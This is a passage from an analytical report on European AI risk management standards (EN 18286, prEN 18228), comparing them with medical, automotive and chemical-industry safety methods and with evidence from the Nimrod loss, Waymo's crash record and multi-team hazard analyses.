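EN 18286 is finished. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support in January at the enquiry, the stage in which national bodies vote and comment, and drew 1,288 comments. A revised version went to a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* announced its approval, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), dated July, announced its publication. According to Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, the standard was cited in the Official Journal on 14 October.

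The risk management standard is at an earlier stage. The European enquiry on prEN 18228 opened on 7 May 2026, but countries ran it on different dates. Comments were due by 1 July in Sweden and 9 July in Finland, according to their standards bodies, SIS (2026) and SFS (2026). In Germany, DIN issued the English text in June, and its *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists 11 September to 11 November for a bilingual edition. No overall result appears to be public yet.

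The catalogue page gives 30 March 2027 as the expected publication date. That seems realistic, since EN 18286 took about nine months from the start of its enquiry to publication, even though it failed the first vote. It reached the Official Journal two and a half months later. The draft could also be published sooner. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a standard skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry. The committee would then address the comments in the next version. If this happened to prEN 18228, providers would start work with a text that still contained known faults.

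European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the delay was one reason for amending the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. But the extra time matters for prEN 18228. If it moves at the pace of EN 18286, the Commission could cite it in the spring or summer of 2027, a few months before the first deadline. Until then, a provider can have the presumption of conformity for its quality management system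 but not for the risk process inside it.

How the committee works is also in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that large companies dominated the drafting and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied that it had no record of the experts' affiliations beyond the national body that appointed each one. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. ETUC's newsletter reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants responded and warns that the responses may not be representative.

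In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. But she suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, and repeated the request publicly two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission noted that outsiders can comment during an enquiry, but they may have to pay to read the full draft, which DIN sells from €173.40.

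### Rights, probability and severity

Critics object that multiplying probability by severity works for injuries but not for rights. The draft defines severity as a measure of possible consequences, but an interference with a right does not need to have any. If a stranger reads someone's personal data without consent, that interferes with the person's privacy even if nothing else happens. The provider would have to judge how serious the interference itself is, which is as much a legal question as a technical one.

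Absolute rights are harder still. The draft defines them as rights that nobody may limit, even in an emergency. A provider can't justify violating one by showing that it happens only once in a million uses. Other rights are qualified, meaning the law permits interference under certain conditions. A court would ask whether the interference was necessary and proportionate, which a low probability does not establish.

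The estimated risk also depends on whether the probability refers to one person or to everyone the system affects. Suppose that the recruitment program ranks 100,000 people a year and unlawfully rejects 1 in 1,000. Each applicant's risk is 0.1 per cent, which may look acceptable. But the program would unlawfully reject about 100 people over the year, so a violation of someone's rights would be practically certain.

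Defenders of the draft can reply that it does not require providers to multiply probability by severity. It asks for a combination of the two, lets providers describe severity in words, and has an annex on setting criteria for interference with rights. A provider could rule out any known interference with an absolute right and use probability only to decide where to look hardest for unknown ones. Human rights organisations also use probability and severity. ETUC's newsletter describes a guide to assessing AI's impact on rights, published by the Danish Institute for Human Rights and a European centre for non-profit law, which recommends discussing how severe and how likely the negative impacts are, including with people who might be affected. The objection is therefore convincing against a single risk score, but less so against the draft as a whole. The example of the 100,000 applicants shows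 that the file at least needs to state whether a probability applies to one person, one decision or a year of use.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria but does not specify an acceptable level of risk, so the company that profits from selling the recruitment program decides how much unfairness is tolerable. A strict company might withdraw a program that a more lenient competitor would sell, and both could have followed the standard.

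The draft limits this freedom. It defines acceptable risk by the current values of society, not those of the provider. It expects providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and an annex covers the objective evidence behind the criteria. A note describes consultation, including with people the system affects, as useful when defining the criteria, and the draft recognises charities and advocacy groups as possible representatives. But the note does not require consultation, and evidence of how often a program treats people unfairly cannot settle how often society should tolerate it.

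A uniform limit would be no easier to defend, because the same error rate could be trivial in a program that sorts CVs by language and intolerable in one that decides who gets an interview. The draft leaves room for legislators to set limits for particular uses, but Article 9 does not set any. In the meantime, requiring providers to write down their criteria before the analysis gives some protection, because they cannot then quietly fit the criteria to the results. But the draft allows updates to the criteria, so an inspector would want to see the date of every change and the reason for it.

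### Comparing the files

A free choice of technique also makes the files harder to compare. If one maker of recruitment programs used FMEA and another used STPA, the first might list 60 ways components could fail, while the second might list 15 unsafe control actions by employers and developers. A regulator could not conclude from these counts that the first program was more dangerous or that its maker had been more thorough.

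The common process would help an inspector know where to look, because both files would have to state an intended purpose, trace hazards to harms and compare the remaining risks with criteria. The inspector could also follow one important harm, such as the rejection of applicants with employment gaps, through both files. But according to the PHASE guideline, FMEA is weaker than STPA at revealing hazards in the way a company works, so a provider that used only FMEA might submit a complete file that still misses hazards of this kind.

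The Commission may object to giving providers too much freedom in their choice of method. Under its checklist for harmonised standards, described in its reply to the Ombudsman, requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible. Smith gives the selection of controls from a list, as in ISO/IEC 42001, as an example of what a harmonised standard may not permit. When the Commission reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, one of its main criticisms was about the level of detail in the technical requirements. However, JTC 21 has since revised prEN 18228, and choosing a technique to find hazards is different from choosing which safeguards to apply. A free choice of technique would be easier to defend if providers had to record why their technique suited the system and what kinds of hazard it tends to miss.

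## The case for separate methods in each sector

A small company may struggle to justify its choice of technique, especially if specialists in its industry have analysed similar products for decades. Supporters of sector standards would let those specialists write the rules. A sepsis alarm and a robotaxi can both kill someone by failing to detect something, but the alarm's makers need to know how infections develop in premature babies, and the robotaxi's makers need to know how cyclists behave at junctions. A list of hazards covering both products would be mostly irrelevant to each. People may also accept more risk from a device that could help a sick baby than from a taxi that endangers pedestrians who gain nothing from the ride.

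### Medical devices

ISO 14971 (current edition 2019) covers all medical devices, from syringes to software. Its process follows nearly the same sequence as the draft AI standard prEN 18228, so device makers would find little new in the draft's steps.

In an annex to ISO 14971, the probability of harm is P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises and P2 is the probability that it leads to harm. Suppose the sepsis program fails to raise the alarm for 1 in 20 infected babies, and 1 in 10 of those babies suffers lasting harm as a result. The probability of lasting harm is then 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 200 infected babies. A more accurate model would lower P1, and having a nurse examine every baby regardless of the alarm would lower P2.

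The standard lets manufacturers choose their own technique, and its companion report, ISO/TR 24971, describes several, including FMEA, fault tree analysis and HAZOP. Manufacturers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, although EU law requires them to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. If a risk remains too high and further control is impracticable, the manufacturer can try to show that the medical benefits outweigh it. This argument makes sense for a medical device because it may save the same patient it puts at risk, but it makes less sense for a recruitment program, whose benefits go mainly to employers.

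In 2023 the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation and the British standards body BSI published a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, known in the US as AAMI TIR34971. It keeps the ISO 14971 process and adds topics to consider, such as poor data, bias, users who trust the software too much, and systems that continue to learn. For the sepsis program, a manufacturer might ask whether the babies in the training data resemble those on the ward. Rismani and colleagues identified similar problems using their control structures. Most of the guide's topics would apply equally to a recruitment program, so it is weaker evidence for a separate medical method than its title suggests.

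Medical regulators usually receive the analysis itself. In its 2023 guidance on device software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to submit a risk management plan, a risk assessment and a report. In the EU, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices give their technical documentation, including the results of risk management, to a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products. ISO 14971 is voluntary in both places, but the FDA recognises it, and manufacturers that follow its European version are presumed to comply with EU medical device law.

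### Four standards for one car

The car industry has separate safety standards for different causes of danger. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022) covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts both standards to AI components and their data. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the whole vehicle is safe enough.

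| Standard | What it covers | Example in a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | A short circuit disables the brakes |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance and foreseeable misuse | Low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components, including their training data | The training images contain too few wheelchair users |
| UL 4600 | The argument for the safety of the whole product | The company claims that wheelchair users are rare but has no figures for the city |

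Under ISO 26262, analysts score each hazardous event for severity (up to 3), exposure to the driving situation (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3), meaning how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid harm. A table converts the scores into a safety integrity level, and adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management. Total brake failure on a motorway would score 10. The scale suits cars with drivers, who can often steer to avoid harm, but a robotaxi has no driver, so controllability is much less useful for distinguishing between events.

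Even within this industry, engineers do not agree on one technique for finding hazards. In the University of York guide *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins considers the techniques suggested in ISO 26262, such as brainstorming, checklists and FMEA, not particularly effective for automated driving because there are too many situations to cover. HAZOP and STPA are the most common alternatives. Hawkins cites a US government study that used both on a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. The analysts identified 113 hazardous malfunctions with HAZOP, by applying seven guide words to each of 24 functions, and more than 1,000 causal factors with STPA. These figures count different things, so they don't prove that STPA was more thorough, but they give some idea of how much a reviewer might have to read.

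A handbook from the German car industry association (VDA, 2025) has separate chapters on FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and several other techniques. Separate methods for each sector would therefore mean, at least for cars, a set of methods rather than a single one.

The history of SAE International's guidance on STPA also weakens the sector view. The first version of J3187, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations* (2022), was for automotive systems. Fifteen months later, SAE extended it to safety-critical systems in any industry, and in September 2023 it added an appendix on using STPA for the kind of problem ISO 21448 covers. *SAE J3307*, its 2025 standard for all industries, may be used to help meet regulatory requirements. Rebstock found that STPA and related methods were also becoming dominant in the nuclear industry for complex digital systems.

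### What a carmaker has to show

The rules for approving automated vehicles name methods as options. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles in limited settings, such as shuttles on a fixed route and cars that park themselves. It remains in force, with amendments up to March 2026. In its original wording, the manufacturer's safety approach "may be based on" FMEA, fault tree analysis and STPA, or any similar appropriate process.

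The regulation is much stricter about content. The analysis must cover eight topics, including interactions with other vehicle systems, foreseeable misuse, cyberattacks and operational problems such as a lost connection or poor maintenance. The manufacturer submits a description of the system and its safety concept to the approval authority but keeps the detailed analysis, which it must make available for inspection and preserve for ten years after production ends. The authority spot-checks whether the safety argument is logical and whether the manufacturer has put it into practice. It also has the vehicle tested, including with simulated faults. The manufacturer needs a separate certificate for its safety management system, the organisation and procedures it uses to manage safety.

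Unlike ISO 14971, the regulation gives a benchmark for acceptable risk. The vehicle must pose no more risk than manually driven vehicles in similar services and situations, and a footnote suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would have three or four deaths over the 36.5 million hours it runs each year. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify the choice.

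The UN's Economic Commission for Europe, where many countries agree common vehicle rules, takes a similar approach in UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. The regulation lists the same three methods as options and requires spot checks of selected hazards. It also requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and the predecessor of ISO 21448, so experience in medical risk management alone would not qualify someone.

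In June 2026 countries adopted two broader sets of rules, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, for vehicles that can do all the driving in defined conditions, including those that sometimes ask a driver to take over. Manufacturers must have audited safety management systems and prove that their test environments are credible (UN News, 2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the safety case as central to the approach. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

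Officials are still working out how to apply them. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a UK paper from September that found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Japan raised the separate problem that some new cars use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. An analyst can't easily apply guide words to each function of such a car if the functions aren't separate inside the model. Senczyszyn and colleagues had the same difficulty with their drone, so in this respect these cars are more like that drone than like older cars.

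A sector standard has not produced agreement on acceptable risk either. The European footnote starts from accident data, which include crashes caused by drunk or tired drivers. Regulation 185 uses a "competent and careful human driver" as its comparison, and GlobalAutoRegs records proposed guidance that would let manufacturers apply this idea in different ways. National rules differ too. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published its own mandatory standard in July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, asked in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) whether the draft global rules conflicted with American ones, and is consulting on voluntary guidance until July 2027.

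### The chemical plant precedent

The US rule for chemical plants, 29 CFR 1910.119, has long let employers choose among methods of analysis while setting strict requirements for the team, the topics and the renewal of the analysis. It also covers what happens after the analysis, which the PHASE guideline does not. The employer must deal promptly with the team's recommendations, document how it resolved them, schedule the necessary actions and tell the affected workers about them. Under a similar rule for AI, a hospital whose analysts recommended removing a misleading variable from the sepsis model would have to record how it responded and inform the ward staff.

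The precedent is less helpful on where one sector ends and another begins. The rule applies to listed chemicals above certain quantities, for example 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia. A fertiliser plant and a large refrigerated food warehouse can both fall under it because both hold enough ammonia to kill people. Regulators grouped these sites by hazard rather than by trade. They could try the same with AI, for instance by grouping all systems that rank people, but AI has no obvious equivalent of a chemical's weight for deciding which systems are dangerous enough to include.

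### Machinery and the AI Act

The EU took a step towards sector rules in 2026. Annex I of the AI Act lists product safety laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements can apply directly to AI safety components in products under Section A, but for Section B the EU has to introduce such requirements through the product law itself. Cars were in Section B from the start. Regulation 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved machinery from Section A to Section B and came into force on 27 July.

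Lawmakers wanted to avoid overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says manufacturers should no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. The Commission has until August 2028 to add requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers must still assess risks, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to use current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology.

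In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out the European Trade Union Confederation's objection to the simplified rules. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record exists to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that the change leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific law until the Commission acts. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but those standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

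The gap itself is less of a concern, because the AI Act's high-risk duties have been postponed to August 2028 and would not have applied to the forklift's maker before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. From January 2027 the Machinery Regulation will also require an outside body to assess safety components that rely on self-evolving machine learning. The unions have a stronger point about the period afterwards, when the forklift's maker could have lighter duties than the maker of a comparable product in Section A if the Commission is late or leaves out requirements such as automatic logs.

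Other sectors could follow in part. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes a new power for the Commission to limit how far the AI Act applies to Section A products whose own laws already contain specific rules for AI.

### Which differences matter

The two sectors differ on all six things a standard could specify, but only some of these differences come from the products themselves.

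| What a standard could fix | Medical devices | Road vehicles | Reason to keep them separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Harm includes damage to property and the environment | In ISO 26262, harm means injury or damage to people's health | Weak |
| Steps | One process for all causes | Different standards for faults, poor performance and AI | Weak |
| Record | A risk management file | A safety case, with the detailed analysis kept by the manufacturer | Weak |
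| Lists of hazards | Delayed diagnosis, clinicians' overtrust | Glare, vehicles cutting in, lost connections | Strong |
| Acceptable risk | Balance of medical benefit and risk | Comparison with human driving | Strong |
| Competence and review | Clinical knowledge | Knowledge of traffic and vehicle safety standards | Strong |

Much of the difference in the top half of the table is due to history. A carmaker could use a single process, and a hospital supplier could present its analysis as a safety case. General standards are already entering sector rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that carmakers run an AI management system aligned with ISO/IEC 42001 alongside their management systems for safety and cybersecurity.

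Leaving the vocabulary to each sector can also narrow the analysis. Neither ISO 14971 nor ISO 26262 counts an invasion of privacy as harm in itself. A sepsis program that leaked patients' records, or a robotaxi that filmed people outside a clinic, could therefore pass a careful safety analysis unless another law required someone to consider privacy. Sector experts may be best at finding familiar hazards, but they are also used to ignoring whatever their standards leave out.

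The bottom half of the table is harder to standardise across sectors. A committee of AI experts could ask every developer to consider poor data, as the machine learning guide does, but it would be unlikely to know which blood test shows that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Sector lists have limits too. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to tell carmakers that its examples are not exhaustive and that they must tailor each safety case to the system and the conditions in which it will drive.

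### Systems without a sector

Purely sectoral rules would leave many AI systems without a standard method, because these systems have no industry regulator to write one. Nobody approves recruitment software as a type of product the way authorities approve cars, which is one reason the AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use and prEN 18228 matters to developers of such software. The image generators that Rismani and colleagues studied are neither medical devices nor vehicles, and film-makers have no safety authority with experience of losses such as reduced creativity.

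Other AI systems fall outside a sector because of how their makers describe them. Whether medical device law applies depends largely on the manufacturer's intended purpose for the product. A company that sells a chatbot as a general assistant may never have to apply ISO 14971, even if thousands of people ask the chatbot about chest pain. A rival that markets a similar chatbot for checking symptoms could need a full risk management file.

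A model used in several sectors creates the opposite problem. Suppose one company's language model summarises hospital notes, runs a car's voice assistant and sorts job applications. Three teams would analyse it under three sets of rules. Each would know its own product well but perhaps little about how the supplier trained the model. If the hospital's team found a flaw, the other two might never hear about it, and an update from the supplier could make all three analyses out of date at once.

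In October 2026 the UK and its vehicle approval authority considered whether a supplier could get separate approval for an automated driving system before a carmaker installs it. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the expected benefits as independent audits and fewer repeated assessments. The difficulties include dividing the requirements between the companies, suppliers that withhold information and uncertainty about who is legally responsible. These problems arise even within one sector, where every customer would be building a vehicle.

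## The case for judging systems by test and field results

An approval authority could avoid much of this argument over who analyses what by measuring how well the finished car drives. On this view, regulators should focus mainly on test results and records of use, because a system can be dangerous even when its analysis is complete on paper. Developers could then use STPA, FMEA or any other method, since none would earn them approval by itself.

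The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, comes close to this position. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes from crash records that Waymo's driverless taxis are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He worries that US data collection is too poor to monitor a large expansion. Eric Teoh, who led the study, wants better data so that regulators can make sure the cars stay safe as they spread. Both look for evidence of safety in how the cars perform on the road, though neither proposes abolishing hazard analysis.

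Major Holden, a former railway inspector, made a similar complaint about paperwork decades ago in evidence to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash in London. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) quotes him as saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

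### The Nimrod and its safety case

The best-documented failure of safety paperwork concerns the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

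The original manufacturers had prepared the aircraft's safety case under contract for several hundred thousand pounds. According to Haddon-Cave, nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few people there knew the safety case existed. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session, although 40 per cent of the risks had not been closed off or properly mitigated.

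The Nimrod's file had an entry for the fatal risk, but nobody had resolved it. This makes the Nimrod an awkward example for people who want regulators to stop reading files, because an inspector with no knowledge of aircraft could have seen that the file was incomplete by counting the entries still open.

Haddon-Cave blamed the way people did the work. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risks and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave also found wider faults in military safety cases, including audits of process instead of substance and documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. But he still called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping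 them under the name "risk cases", making them much shorter, and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them.

Field results had not protected the crew either. The design flaw was decades old, and Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without alarming anyone. A regulator who counted only lost aircraft would have had little warning, and one who knew about the leaks would have recognised the danger only after working out where the fuel could go.

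### Leveson's objection to safety cases

Leveson's criticism goes further than Haddon-Cave's, because it concerns the purpose of a safety case as well as its quality. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) discusses how regulators decide whether a risk is acceptable and what evidence they require. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises one of the main objections, which is that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is (confirmation bias). Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that Leveson thinks safety cases may do harm even apart from their cost.

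The objection is to asking people to defend a conclusion they already hold, not to hazard analysis itself. Leveson co-wrote the STPA Handbook, and an STPA analyst starts from the losses and looks for ways they could happen.

It is unclear how serious the bias is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, describes research suggesting that an untainted safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the bias, if it was such a big problem, did not badly affect the engineers who review civil aircraft designs for the US regulator. The question is fair, but aviation also learns from thorough accident investigations, so its safety record does not prove that reviewers are unbiased. Habli and colleagues take the risk of bias seriously but reject some other objections,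 such as the claim that developers only write safety cases at the end of a project.

Critics also argue that polishing the hazard analysis record takes up time engineers could spend testing the system. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their days writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so.

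### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo has the largest public record of driverless cars in use. It compared its crash rates over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below the human rate of 3.77. They were in 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, although that figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

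Waymo has an interest in these results, but it publishes the data behind them, and an outside study supports the main finding. IIHS found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Companies have to report even minor bumps that few drivers would report to the police, so the researchers had to judge which incidents an ordinary person would have reported. They kept only 22 per cent of 736 crashes from several companies. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company disclosed its mileage.

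The results also depend on which crashes a study counts. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there over a longer period. Both figures can be right, so a regulator setting a pass mark would have to say which kind of crash it applied to.

Critics also point out that the taxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a collision (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo convincingly answers that its reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is about as large, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. A bigger limitation is that both comparisons exclude freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen.

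In May 2026 Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed restrictions. The company made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, in a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

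Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the recent incidents and that no car hit anything. In this report's terms, there was a hazard but no loss, so a table of crashes would have included none of these incidents. A regulator who judged Waymo by its injury rate alone would have had no reason to act.

But the DMV did not learn of the problem from a hazard analysis either. After May everyone involved knew that the cars could enter construction zones, and a file could have accurately listed the hazard, the cause and the correction. Only the behaviour of three cars on Route 101 showed that the correction had failed. The episode therefore supports judging systems by results, provided that results include dangerous behaviour as well as injuries. The DMV also requires results before it lifts the ban, since Waymo must demonstrate that its corrective action works.

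Waymo says it determines whether a new version is safe enough before release, through its safety case and related tests, and uses its crash record as a check afterwards. That record also pools many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by older versions. Starting a new count with each version would avoid this problem but make each count much smaller.

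### How much a clean record proves

The number of trials matters most for rare harms. Suppose that each trial of a system fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After such a run, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, because the run would be even less likely at any higher rate. For large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

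After 20 flights without a failure, as with the drone that Senczyszyn and colleagues tested, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 15 per cent, close to the exact figure of 14. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without one. Those trials also have to resemble real use, because three million trips along the same sunny road would prove very little about driving in snow.

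Such a test is also hard to pass. A system with a true failure rate of one in a million has only a 5 per cent chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 28 million. A regulator who required three million trials without a failure would reject many systems that meet the limit.

Confirming that automated vehicles meet the EU's suggested limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. A company with 100 test cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need 82 years. A fleet of 10,000 would need ten months, but the cars would already be in wide use by then, long after the regulator had approved them. Even Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

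Waiting for certainty can also cause harm. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation in which releasing self-driving cars only slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The argument is strong once there is good evidence that the cars are at least slightly better, but early test miles cannot provide that evidence for deaths.

Testing suits common harms because they occur often enough to show up in a trial. If a trial of a recruitment program produced 100 unlawful rejections, investigators who could recognise them would learn more from those cases than from a long file explaining why the program should be fair.

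### Knowing what to test

Defenders of hazard analysis reply that someone has to decide what to test, and ordinary driving is a slow way to learn about rare situations. Suppose a robotaxi meets one construction closure in every 10,000 miles of freeway. To show that it enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, it would have to pass 3,000 closures without entering one, which would take 30 million miles of ordinary driving. Testers who already know that closures are dangerous could stage 100 a day on a private road and finish in a month, though they would have to vary the cones, signs and lighting as much as real road crews do.

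A hazard analysis can also show that a test is misleading, such as one that scores the flawed sepsis model on past hospital records. Adding more records of the same kind would only make the model's good score look more certain.

Supporters of testing can reply that analysts can list only the hazards they think of, whereas a test or an accident can reveal hazards nobody expected. The reaction that the designers of Shell's Moerdijk plant had ruled out had already occurred at other Shell plants. Testers can also take their scenarios from accident records instead of a hazard analysis. Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. However, records of human crashes are a poor guide to mistakes that only software makes.

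Field data can show a pattern without explaining it. In Waymo's comparison, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the human rate, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below. Other drivers may be following the taxis too closely, or the taxis may be braking too suddenly. Each explanation would require a different safety constraint, so analysts still have to identify the cause.

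Testers can nevertheless start with much less than a full hazard analysis. They need to know which outcomes are unacceptable and which states are dangerous, roughly the first step of STPA, but not what causes them. The DMV could see that a driverless car among road workers was dangerous without knowing why the software had sent it there. A list of these outcomes and states is still difficult to write for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses, and testing cannot make up for a loss the list omits.

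## Whether different analysts reach the same results

A list of losses or hazards also depends on who writes it. Suppose two competent teams analyse the same recruitment program under the same standard, and both produce complete files with every link in place. If each team has found serious hazards that the other never considered, both files are inadequate even though they conform to the standard. An inspector who received only one file could not tell that it was inadequate. A company could also influence the result by choosing which analysts to use.

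If the two teams' lists differ widely, this suggests that neither list is enough by itself, unless the extra entries are trivial or wrong. Lists that agree could still be incomplete, since both teams could overlook the same hazard.

### Seven teams at one ammonia store

The chemical industry has tested on a large scale whether different analysts reach the same results. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the ASSURANCE project, in which seven European teams analysed the same ammonia storage site between 1998 and 2001. The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a station for road tankers. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once and could ask the staff questions, but they chose their own techniques. Some started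 with an accident and worked back to its causes, some used HAZOP or a similar method, and others went through checklists of possible leaks.

The scenarios the teams selected differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events. This gives some support to standardising the process while letting analysts choose their method.

The teams' numbers agreed far less. Their estimates of how often the arm that unloads the road tankers would rupture or disconnect ranged from about once in 480 years to once in 6.7 million years, a 14,000-fold difference. Their estimates of the distance at which ammonia from a burst ship's tank would still reach a given concentration ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

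The teams' ranking of the accidents depended on their method. Six teams estimated probabilities, and all six rated a road tanker bursting as the least likely of the scenarios they had in common. The seventh team counted how many independent faults each accident would require and ranked the same event among the most likely, because one or two faults would be enough to cause it, however improbable those faults were.

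Much of the spread came from choices that were not visible in the final figures. When estimating the chance of a major leak from the pipeline, one team counted 10 metres of pipe and another 1,000. Some teams allowed for equipment that stood idle most of the year, while others assumed constant use. Even teams that used the same data source sometimes took different failure rates from it. Teams also interpreted words such as "catastrophic" and "likely" differently.

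A team's own error margins don't reliably show how much results differ between teams. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which the margins were much narrower than those differences. They want analysts to report their assumptions clearly enough for the authorities to trace them. An AI standard could easily require the same. This reporting would matter more for prEN 18228 than for STPA, because prEN 18228 calls for providers to estimate probabilities.

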